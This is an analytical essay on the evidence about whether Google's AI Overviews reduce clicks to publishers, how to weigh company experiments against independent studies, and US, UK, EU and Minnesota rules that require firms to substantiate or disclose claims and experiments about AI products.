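AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places on many search pages, usually above the links. Publishers say the summaries reduce visits to their sites. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, responded in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025). She wrote that total clicks to websites from unpaid results had been "relatively stable year-over-year" and that "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly go back, had risen slightly. She gave no figures. Search Engine Roundtable noted that AI Overviews had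 launched in the US more than a year earlier, so both years in Reid's comparison included them.

#### Pew's browsing data

Reid was replying to outside reports of large losses, including one the Pew Research Center had published a few weeks earlier. Pew's researchers describe their methods in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in an overview about 1% of the time.

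Google tends to show overviews for longer searches and for questions, and such searches might lead to fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. They collected the search pages in April, so some pages may have changed since people saw them.

According to PPC Land, Google said that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent its search traffic. Google could be right, because people who agree to install tracking software may not search like everyone else. But Pew drew its participants from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses. Google also offered no figures of its own, though it knows what a representative set of searches looks like.

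#### A randomized experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided most of these problems by randomizing. They paid 1,065 US adults to keep an extension in their desktop Chrome browser for two weeks. For one random group, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around it that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

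On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. The overview therefore reduced clicks by 38%. On searches that did not trigger one, the two groups clicked at similar rates, as expected. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision changed the reduction to 39.8%.

The experiment can also be used to estimate the bias in Pew's approach. In the control group, people made 0.38 clicks on searches with an overview and 0.63 on searches without one. A Pew-style comparison gives a reduction of 40%, almost the same as the randomized 38%. Differences between searches that trigger overviews and those that don't therefore had little effect on the estimate in this sample, and Pew's result deserves more credit than it did in 2025. But Pew recorded only what people did next, while Agarwal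 and Sen counted every click, so the two percentages still shouldn't be averaged.

#### Whether Google's statement can also be true

Reid's claim concerned total clicks, and overviews appeared on only about 42% of searches in the experiment, so the reduction in clicks across all searches works out at about 16%. If the number of searches grew by nearly a fifth for other reasons, total clicks would stay level even though every affected website lost visitors it would otherwise have had. Reid compared two years that both had overviews, so only the spread of overviews between those years would affect the comparison. If overviews appeared on an extra 10% of searches, clicks per search would fall by about 4%, which Google could fairly call "relatively stable".

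Reid also wrote that overviews lead people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between the two groups, though two weeks may be too short for new habits to form.

Google's claim about quality conflicts more directly with the experiment. In a later interview, reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where people open a page, grab a fact and leave. If so, bounces should make up a smaller share of the remaining clicks. According to PPC Land, the revised paper measured how often people used the back button or left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of the three measures differed meaningfully between the groups, so in this sample bounces and other clicks fell by about the same proportion.

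Critics of Google can also go beyond the evidence. *No Cure Without Evidence* (Radsch, 2026), a commentary on the experiment, claims in a headline that overviews "Give Users Nothing". In the final survey, the two groups gave similar ratings, on five-point scales, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easily they found it. Such ratings could easily miss a saving of a few seconds per search, and the survey didn't test whether people found the right answer.

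Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied Wikipedia instead. They used the gradual release of AI Overviews to estimate that overviews reduced visits from search engines by about 5%, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes their measure of visits. The 5% is an average over all of Wikipedia's search traffic, including searches that showed no overview, so it doesn't contradict the 38%. Wikipedia is also one of the sources that overviews cite most often, which may have reduced its losses.

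For US desktop searches that trigger an overview, the randomized experiment should get nearly all the weight. It is still a working paper, its participants are people who take paid online surveys, and its public registry entry, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists a planned sample of about 1,500. But Google's statement contains no estimate to weigh against the experiment's results.

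### Independence or scale

Researchers disagree about whether large experiments by platforms should count for more than smaller independent studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see "no reason to prioritize potentially biased experiments over independent observational approaches", or to prefer large samples with a high risk of bias to smaller independent ones. They argue that demanding huge samples favors companies, which can test millions of users without paying them or asking an ethics board. They add that researchers can establish causes in many ways without an experiment, and that journals that insist on experiments leave the research to whoever controls the platform. They don't want to end collaboration with companies, which can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get.

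Agarwal and Sen argue for platform experiments, though their own study was small and independent. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, they said the best way to measure the effect would be to work with the platform and run a field experiment on millions of users, and added that "Google must have done that internally". Most earlier studies had compared periods before and after the launch, or searches with and without overviews, which they considered too weak to show causation.

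The weighting formula shows when each side is right. In the worked example, the outside study gets 74% of the weight even though its standard error is three times as large, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues would want. But the company's study gets 90% if it was properly randomized and warrants an allowance of 1 point, while the outside study compared users with non-users and warrants 3. "No reason" is therefore too strong. Self-selection can cause large errors in independent studies too, and readers can't assume its effect will be as small as it was for AI Overviews.

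The two sides also worry about different errors. Randomization removes self-selection, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a convenient outcome to measure or withholding a bad result. If Google has run the experiment that Agarwal and Sen describe, it may be the best evidence on AI Overviews, but outsiders can't give it any weight until they see the result.

Agarwal and Sen's extension shows that academics can sometimes randomize a company's product without its permission, if people use the product in a browser and the feature is easy to hide. The extension wouldn't work in Google's phone app, and even on a desktop it couldn't measure everything well. People clicked on ads only about twice per hundred searches with an overview, whether or not the extension hid it, and Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they could have missed a small change. Such a change could be worth a great deal to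 Google. A test on millions of users would detect it, so the platform's scale is useful for this kind of question, provided someone outside the company can check the result.

### What each grade of evidence can support

The table grades company evidence from weakest to strongest. Each grade assumes that the company measured the outcome its claim is about, so even an audited test of clicks is poor evidence about well-being.

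| Grade | What the company provides | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A percentage with no explanation | Asking for the evidence |
| 2 | A comparison of named groups without random assignment | Describing who uses a product and what they do, but not what the product causes |
| 3 | A randomized test, but only the headline result | Opening an inquiry or running a small trial |
| 4 | A randomized test with group sizes, dates, main metric and standard error | A rough estimate with a bias allowance; decisions that are easy to reverse |
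| 5 | The same, preregistered, with all outcomes and related tests | An estimate of size for a policy or an investment |
| 6 | The same, with outsiders auditing the assignment, data and analysis | Decisions that are costly to reverse, such as large damages or removing a safeguard |

Amazon's 60% figure for Rufus and Google's claim that clicks are "relatively stable" are grade 1. Adobe's comparison of AI visitors with others is grade 2. Meta's trial of its ad-writing model is grade 4, so an advertiser could reasonably try the tool but shouldn't budget for a 6.7% gain. The large button tests described earlier come close to grade 5, because the team chose the main metric and test length in advance.

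Readers may still need to allow for a lot of bias in a detailed test if money depends on the result. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment to measure how much advertising revenue news brought in. The company removed news from its services for some users, long enough for them to change their habits. Google calls the answer "fairly definitive", but European publishers want payment for their content, so Google benefits from a low figure. A publisher could use the result as a starting point for negotiation and ask for an audit before accepting it as the price.

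The grade of evidence a decision needs also depends on how much harm waiting could do. A regulator can reasonably order a temporary warning label on grade 3 evidence if the possible harm is serious and the label is easy to remove. Not acting is also a decision. In September 2025, according to Radsch, US District Judge Amit Mehta declined to order Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products, noting that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". The first draft of Agarwal and Sen's experiment appeared seven months later.

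Company evidence should sometimes outweigh a published study. The clearest case is rounded buttons, where the tests on millions of users should count for much more than the journal article based on 919 visits. A good company test should also outweigh an academic study when the product has changed since the study was done. If a retailer randomly hid its links from ChatGPT in some regions this year and published the full results, they would be better evidence of the sales ChatGPT now brings to that retailer than Kaiser and Schulze's data from 2025.

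A company's result can also deserve extra weight because it is unwelcome to the company, but such results are easy to misjudge. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wants Google to give publishers more control over how its AI uses their pages. Publishers can already keep their text out of AI Overviews, but only by also removing the short descriptions under their ordinary search links. As evidence that this loses publishers too much traffic, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) cites Google's own research, which found that showing less detail reduced traffic to publishers by 45%.

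Google published the figure in February 2019 in a blog post against a European copyright law, when a large loss of traffic helped its argument. The figure therefore needs the same discount for motive as any other favorable claim, even though it now hurts Google and so looks like an admission. The CMA also relied on internal data it had requested from Google. That may be better evidence, but what the data show is blacked out in the published document.

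## Rules that require evidence before a claim is made

In the United States, a company that advertises a factual claim must already have evidence for it. If the company lacks this evidence, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, does not have to prove the claim false to act against the company. This is useful for claims about AI's influence, because usually only the company has the data that could prove them false.

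### The reasonable-basis standard

The rule comes from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn product, which the company advertised as anesthetizing nerves in sensitive skin. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, the FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before making it. The law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* pointed out that this requirement applies even if the product works as advertised.

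The FTC (1984) later explained its reasoning in a policy statement on advertising substantiation. The argument has four steps:

1. An ad makes an objective claim about a product, either directly or by implication.
2. The claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it.
3. People would rely on the claim less if they knew that the advertiser had no such basis.
4. An advertiser without one has therefore deceived them, whether or not the claim turns out to be true.

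An advertiser that says "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the support it describes. If the advertiser doesn't mention any support, the FTC decides how much evidence is needed by considering six factors: the type of claim, the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence specialists would expect. The FTC gives no formula for combining these factors, so a company can't always know in advance how much evidence is enough.

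Evidence obtained after an ad has run does not undo the violation. The FTC may still consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, judging the earlier evidence, or setting the terms of an order. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the agency will often decide a case isn't worth bringing.

### When the evidence must be scientific

For some claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". A 2025 order against a company that sells an AI-detection tool (*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*) defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively. The profession must also generally accept that they give accurate and reliable results, and the evidence must be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". A company with one favorable test and four unfavorable ones therefore can't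 rely on the favorable one alone.

Randomization isn't part of the definition, and the FTC has mainly insisted on randomized trials for health claims. In the 1984 Thompson Medical case, it required two well-controlled clinical trials to support a claim that a cream relieved arthritis pain. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court agreed that a company needed at least one randomized trial before claiming that pomegranate juice treats or prevents disease, but held that the FTC had not justified requiring two trials for every such claim.

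Even for health products, the law does not require a trial for every claim. In *FTC v. QT, Inc.*, a 2008 case about a bracelet sold for pain relief, another appeals court ruled against the seller but said that nothing in the FTC Act requires placebo-controlled, double-blind studies. An AI company could therefore have a reasonable basis for some claims without an A/B test. A claim that a product changes people's behavior is harder to support without one, because specialists know how badly self-selection can distort non-randomized comparisons.

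### A claim about healthier food

Suppose a company advertises that "our assistant makes users 20% more likely to choose healthier food, based on internal testing". The claim is objective because it attributes a specific numerical effect to the assistant. The ad also cites testing as support, so before running it, the company must have completed a test that found an effect of about 20%. Describing the testing as "internal" discloses that the company did it, but doesn't lower the standard.

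Together, "makes" and "testing" probably also imply that the company compared people who had the assistant with similar people who did not. A consumer survey could show whether readers understand the ad that way, and the FTC accepts such surveys as evidence. The company also needs evidence for any other reasonable interpretation of the ad. If the ad showed someone checking their blood sugar, it might imply a benefit for people with diabetes, and supporting that claim would probably require a clinical trial.

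The six factors favor a randomized test for the claim as written. Customers can't discover an average effect by using the assistant themselves. A false claim might cost most of them only a subscription fee, but some may rely on the assistant instead of a dietitian. Withholding software from a random group is cheap, and specialists would expect the company to do it.

A test might have 10,000 people in each group, with 30% of the control group and 36% of the treatment group choosing the healthier of two meals. The difference is 6 percentage points, or a 20% lift, with a 95% interval for the lift of about 15% to 25%, which is reasonable support for the 20% figure. If each group had only 500 people, the same percentages would give an interval from under 1% to about 43%. The company could then say that the assistant seemed to help in a small test, but it would have little support for the 20% figure.

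An investigator should be able to find these records, all dated before the ad:

- a test plan that names the main metric and defines "healthier"
- the version of the assistant and the instructions it ran on
- the number of people assigned to each group and any exclusions
- an analysis of everyone assigned, including those who ignored the assistant
- the results on other metrics and from related tests, especially unfavorable ones
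- an explanation of why the people and meals in the test resemble those in the ad

The table shows evidence that would probably not be enough.

| What the company has | Problem |
|---|---|
| Users choose healthier food 20% more often than non-users | People who already eat well may be more likely to use the assistant |
| 20% of users say they eat better | This measures opinion, and it isn't a 20% increase |
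| A randomized test with 20% more clicks on salad recipes | Clicking on a recipe isn't choosing a meal |
| A 20% lift among people in a weight-loss program | The ad is about users in general |
| A 20% lift in one test and almost none in 19 others | The company ignored most of its evidence |
| A sound test that ended a month after the ad appeared | The company had no basis when it made the claim |

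### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The FTC's case against Workado shows how the agency applies the standard to an AI product. The company, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate on text from systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material.

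According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built the underlying model or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the results for academic text. On other text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

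The test behind the 98.3% figure may have been sound, but Workado wrongly applied a result for research abstracts to marketing copy, and a result for ChatGPT to other companies' models. A shop would make the same mistake if it tested an AI assistant on keen cooks in one country and advertised the result to everyone.

The FTC also simplified the numbers. In a press release, the FTC said that accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", and an official said the product did "no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, while its accuracy on AI-written and human-written text together was as high as 74.5%. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of each, the model must have correctly classified about 95.8% of the human-written text, because

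(53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5.

A coin toss would get only half of the human-written text right. The error doesn't weaken the case against Workado, because the advertised figure was still far too high, but it shows that readers should check a regulator's headline number as carefully as a company's.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued the final order in August 2025. The order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence whenever it claims that a detection product is effective. The evidence must be scientific where experts would expect that. Workado must keep the test data, its reasons for choosing the methods and metrics, and its explanation of why the data suit the product's expected use. For five years after a claim last appears, it must also keep any evidence that contradicts the claim. The order required Workado to email its customers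 about the settlement but imposed no fine. Each future violation could cost up to $53,088.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to add independent testing to the requirements in its Workado order. The agency declined, saying the order already required enough evidence. The FTC's earlier summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), described a requirement to post a statement of the supporting evidence online. The final order has no such requirement, although one provision still refers to a section on a "Public Statement". The FTC can inspect Workado's evidence, but customers have no right to see it.

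The case is a limited guide to claims about influence. It is a settlement, so no court ruled on how much evidence Workado needed. Accuracy is also easier to test than influence, because anyone can give a detector texts whose authors they know, whereas measuring influence requires a control group. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) said that the evidence standards for AI performance claims were still developing.

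### Later cases and a new policy proposal

From 2024 to May 2026, the FTC brought 13 cases against exaggerated or unsupported AI claims, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). The thirteenth was against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms. The FTC alleged that they told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" targeted ads using conversations picked up by smart devices. According to the FTC, the firms actually collected no voice data and resold email lists bought from data brokers. The FTC (2026) finalized the orders in August, and the three firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total.

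That case was about alleged falsehoods, and the firms could not have avoided it by running a better experiment. Other cases came closer to asking whether a company had evidence for its claims. The FTC accused IntelliVision of making false, misleading or unsupported claims that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. Air AI allegedly misled entrepreneurs about how much its product would help their businesses grow. CFO Dive reports that the settlement included an $18 million judgment, but that Air AI's operators would pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. None of these cases depended on whether an A/B test supported a claim about users' behavior.

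The FTC has changed some of its AI policy but kept the reasonable-basis standard. In December 2025, it canceled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and criticized the breadth of the "means and instrumentalities" theory behind part of that case. This theory holds a company responsible for giving others the means to deceive people. DLA Piper notes that the Cox case used a more traditional version, because the smaller firms had supplied Cox with misleading marketing material. The change has more effect on companies whose tools other people misuse than on companies that make unsupported claims about their own products.

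In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI systems that companies distort for undisclosed ideological purposes. It said such distortion could deceive users who reasonably expect objective and accurate answers. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that the proposal treats AI companies' marketing as a partly implied promise that their products are meant to give the best and most reliable answer. Inside Privacy (2026) contrasts this with the FTC's earlier focus on claims about what AI can do. Public comments closed on July 31, and the statement still appears to be a proposal.

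The same reasoning might apply to commercial influence. A shop that advertises its assistant as an impartial guide but secretly tells it to promote sponsored books also breaks an implied promise. But the proposal is about ideology, and the FTC has not announced that its argument extends to commercial influence.

### The investigations of AI companies

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. MLex's *US FTC begins probe of AI-powered chatbots under wide-ranging 6(b) authority* (2025) reports that the orders covered how companies measure, test and monitor possible negative effects. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

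These orders could reveal a company's internal tests to the FTC, even if the company never advertised a claim based on them. They resemble an old FTC practice of sending the same questions about advertising evidence to many companies at once. The FTC abandoned those "rounds" in its 1984 statement because they cost a lot and helped enforcement little. In the 2025 study, however, the FTC wanted to learn about child safety rather than check particular ads.

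A second inquiry is an investigation of possible violations. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the investigation had begun that summer. Two weeks after the FTC's confirmation, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about potential consumer protection violations but declined to say more, according to Cunningham's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

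Most of the other details come from one unnamed person quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). According to this person, the FTC used demands of more than 50 pages each to ask about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies and to request marketing materials. The person also said the FTC planned to make executives testify.

If the source is right, the request for marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies said about safety with what they knew. But investigators could want those materials for other reasons, and the FTC has not said it doubts the evidence behind any particular safety claim. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that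 would keep out smaller competitors. He may therefore suspect the companies of exaggerating danger as well as safety, though his remark doesn't show what the investigation covers.

A separate lawsuit challenges safety claims more explicitly, though it contains allegations rather than findings. Curi reports that on October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

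### Claims the standard doesn't cover well

The standard applies only to objective claims. A company can call its assistant "delightful" or "a smarter way to shop" without evidence, because neither phrase is a measurable claim. Cautious companies therefore have a reason to replace numbers with praise, which may reduce false precision but also gives customers less to check.

#### Statements to investors

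Securities law mainly governs what companies tell investors. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits a company from knowingly or recklessly making false or misleading statements that a reasonable investor would think important. It doesn't require the company to have a reasonable basis for a statement before making it. An executive who honestly repeats a weak internal estimate could therefore avoid liability where an advertiser would not.

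Different standards can apply to the same number depending on where a company uses it. Jassy said that customers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to buy. That may be true, and an investor who sued over the statement would have to prove more than the absence of a randomized test. But Amazon has also put the figure on its website. If that page is advertising, and readers reasonably take it to mean that the assistant causes purchases, the FTC could ask for evidence that it does.

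The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring some securities cases for carelessness alone. In January 2025, it settled with Presto Automation, which had said its AI system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-takers. In reality, people had to help with most orders.

#### Business customers and research papers

Claims made to business customers also face scrutiny. Seven of the last eight FTC cases in DLA Piper's count involved them, and the National Advertising Division said in its Copilot decision that even expert buyers are entitled to accurate ads. Enforcement is harder in practice because many sales presentations happen in private. Getting money back for customers can also be slow. DLA Piper explains that if the Cox case had not settled, the FTC would have needed a final order in its own proceedings and then a second case in federal court.

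Publishing a weak study doesn't normally violate the substantiation rule, because a research paper is usually not an advertisement and US law protects scientific debate much more strongly than advertising. But if Meta's sales staff cited its ad-writing paper to promise advertisers a 6.7% gain, the promise would be advertising, and Meta would need evidence that the result applied to those advertisers.

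#### Silence about harm

A company that makes no claim generally needs no substantiation. It must have evidence to advertise its chatbot as safe for teenagers, but not if it says nothing about teenagers, even if its internal tests found harm. An omission can still be deceptive if it makes the rest of an ad misleading. Securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), although a half-truth can. Rules that require companies to publish experiments would address this gap more directly.

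### Proof in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK advertising code, much like the American rule, requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before an ad appears. If they can't produce adequate evidence, the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's regulator, can rule against the ad without showing that the claim is false.

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to let courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim when appropriate in the circumstances, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company provides too little evidence or none. If the maker of the food assistant refused to release its test because the data were confidential, a European court could treat its claim as inaccurate. In the United States, by contrast, the FTC has to show that the advertiser lacked a reasonable basis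 for the claim.

The directive covers claims to consumers, and a separate EU directive gives courts a similar power over advertising aimed at businesses. None of these rules makes the evidence public by default, so a journalist can still find it hard to check a claim that a regulator has accepted.

### Cost, useful information and free speech

Companies that have to run tests bear the first cost of a substantiation rule, and small companies have fewer users to test on. But a test doesn't need many people to detect a large effect. If 30% of customers normally choose the healthier meal, a test with 80% power needs about 930 people in each group to detect a 20% lift (to 36%), and about 93,000 to detect a 2% lift (to 30.6%). A start-up can check a claim of a large effect fairly cheaply. If it can't afford to check a claim of a small effect, it can describe the assistant's features without promising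 a number.

The rule can also keep useful information from customers. The food assistant might help people, but its maker might lack the money or time to prove it. A stricter standard blocks more false claims but also more true ones, so the FTC's factors include both the benefits of a true claim and the consequences of a false one.

A simple calculation shows how the right standard depends on the stakes. Suppose that publishing a claim does good worth B if it is true and harm worth H if it is false. Publishing it does more good than harm on average if the probability that it is true is greater than

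H / (B + H).

If a true claim does as much good as a false one does harm, the claim needs to be more than 50% likely to be true. If a false claim does nine times as much harm, perhaps because people might change their insulin dose, the threshold is 90%. In the earlier example of a company testing 1,000 ideas, about 78% of the significant wins were real, so an ordinary win would meet the first threshold but not the second. A win at the stricter 0.5% level would meet both. Nobody can measure the good and the harm exactly, but the example supports asking for stronger evidence when errors would be more harmful, rather than demanding the same trial for every claim.

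Free speech law also limits how much evidence the government can require. US courts give advertising less protection than political speech, but the *POM Wonderful* ruling shows that they can reject an evidence requirement stricter than the government can justify. A company can fairly object if the FTC demands two large trials before allowing the company to mention a modest, low-risk benefit.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects more broadly to the 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, arguing that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to a 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress curbed the FTC's powers.

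This objection is stronger against the proposal than against ordinary substantiation. Officials may have to judge which answers to contested questions are accurate in order to decide whether a chatbot distorts its answers for ideological reasons. They can check the food claim just by asking the company for the test it says it ran. Noble and Tsukayama themselves urge the FTC to return to its core job of protecting consumers.

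## Rules that would open company experiments to outsiders

A company that must have evidence for an advertised claim usually has no duty to reveal anything else it found. Suppose a shop tests its AI assistant and finds that customers buy more but also return more. It can advertise the first result and keep the second to itself. A company that advertises nothing can keep all its findings to itself, as Meta did after its pilot study of people who stopped using Facebook.

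Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four main ways to close this gap, and some are already law.

| Remedy | What outsiders learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing experiments | What the company changed and what happened | Any outcome the rule doesn't name |
| Registering experiments in advance | That a test exists and what it was meant to measure | The result, unless another rule requires it |
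| Giving researchers data | Answers to questions the company never asked | Anything the company didn't record, or that nobody knows to request |
| Independent audit | Whether the company's account matches its records | The records, and often the auditor's detailed findings |

### Minnesota's duty to publish experiments

Since July 2025, Minnesota has required social media platforms to publish their experiments. Minnesota Statutes' *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) covers "all product experiments that have been conducted on 1,000 or more users". A platform must describe each experiment on its website, including the conditions it compared, and post the results for every condition, so it cannot show only the version that did best.

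Minnesota Statutes' *325M.32 Scope; Exclusions* limits the law to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state. Only account holders located in Minnesota count as "users." Minnesota has about 1.7% of the US population, so a test on randomly chosen Americans would need around 59,000 people to reach the threshold of 1,000 users. The large tests described in earlier sections would easily exceed that number. If TikTok's holdout of 15 million people had run under this law, it would have included roughly 250,000 Minnesotans.

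The duty to report results is narrower, covering how much people viewed or engaged with three kinds of content: content they rate as high or low quality, content that does or doesn't match their stated preferences, and content that breaks the platform's rules. TikTok would probably have had to report how much rule-breaking content each group saw. The duty doesn't cover mood, purchases or beliefs, so Meta would not have had to report whether people felt less depressed after leaving Facebook.

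Minnesota Statutes' *325M.31 Definitions* doesn't define "product experiment". The law sets no deadline for posting results and doesn't require dates, group sizes or standard errors. A platform could arguably comply by posting a sentence or two of little use to a statistician.

Most AI products fall outside the law. It excludes search providers and online shops whose content doesn't come from users, so it doesn't cover Google's AI Overviews and probably doesn't cover Amazon's shopping assistant. It probably doesn't cover chatbots that people use alone either, because they aren't places to share content with other people. But the duty applies to all of a platform's product experiments, which should include tests of an AI assistant inside Instagram.

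Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Minnesota Statutes' *325M.34 Enforcement Authority* (2024) rules out lawsuits by individuals.

#### The court challenge

NetChoice (2025), a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, sued to block the law the day before it took effect. MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues* reports that the group compares ranking algorithms to editorial decisions, which the state could not force a newspaper to explain. The group also says that the law would expose trade secrets and that phrases such as "the quality of content" are too vague. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied that companies had tested addictive features on residents "effectively in secret", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025).

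The newspaper comparison is stronger against another part of the same law, which requires platforms to explain how they assess content and how much weight those assessments get in ranking. A platform can report an experiment's result, which is a fact about what users did, without defending its editorial judgment. But describing what it changed could reveal some of that judgment.

US courts have been skeptical of similar duties. California passed a law requiring online services to assess and describe how they might expose children to harmful material. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a block on that requirement in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) later granted NetChoice a further injunction against the law. However, California asked companies for opinions about harm, while Minnesota asks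 mostly for facts. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, allowed several of Florida's more factual disclosure rules, though the Supreme Court later set that decision aside for other reasons.

In mid-2026, NetChoice's page on the Minnesota case still listed nothing after the complaint. The group has since brought a second suit. MPR News (2026) reported in April that the new suit concerns health warnings on social media, and NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that it challenges only the warning-label section. Legislators left the duty to publish experiments in place when they amended the transparency law in 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* adds a duty to explain how platforms estimate users' ages, starting in July 2027. The duty to publish experiments therefore appears to remain in force, with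 its constitutionality undecided.

### The DETOUR Act

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, was a bill that would have required large online services to get consent for experiments as well as disclose them. Services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period would have needed each person's express consent before assigning people to groups for "covered research". Accepting general terms of service would not have counted, and neither would consent from anyone under 17, so the bill would in effect have banned such experiments on children and most teenagers.

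The bill would have required a company to tell participants the general purpose of the research every 90 days, and to tell the public about any covered research meant to increase engagement or "product conversion". It didn't require the company to publish results, so outsiders would have learned that an experiment took place but not what the company found.

A review board would have had to approve each study. Each company would have chosen its board's members but would have had to give the FTC their names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest. The FTC would have written rules to protect the boards' independence.

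The bill's definition of covered research included only interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. The 2014 News Feed experiment would probably have qualified. A shop testing whether its chatbot sells more sponsored books could argue that it was trying to change purchases rather than feelings. An earlier version, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2021, covered any behavioral or psychological experiment on users and would have applied to far more A/B tests.

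American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected to the broader wording, arguing that platforms run small tests every day to reduce spam and that scammers could use the reports to work out how to get around the changes. The 2023 definition avoids this problem but excludes most experiments on what people buy and click. The bill died in January 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

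Requiring express consent would also limit the experiments to volunteers. Companies would then lose one of their main advantages over academics, the ability to study everyone who uses a product.

### What clinical trial registries fixed

Medicine has decades of experience with companies that test their own products. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the published journal articles. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials succeeded, whereas the FDA's figure was 51%. The researchers could measure the difference because manufacturers had to file their trials with the regulator.

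Public registration of clinical trials spread quickly once publication depended on it. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered before enrolling patients. When the policy took effect in 2005, the number of trials on the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in five months.

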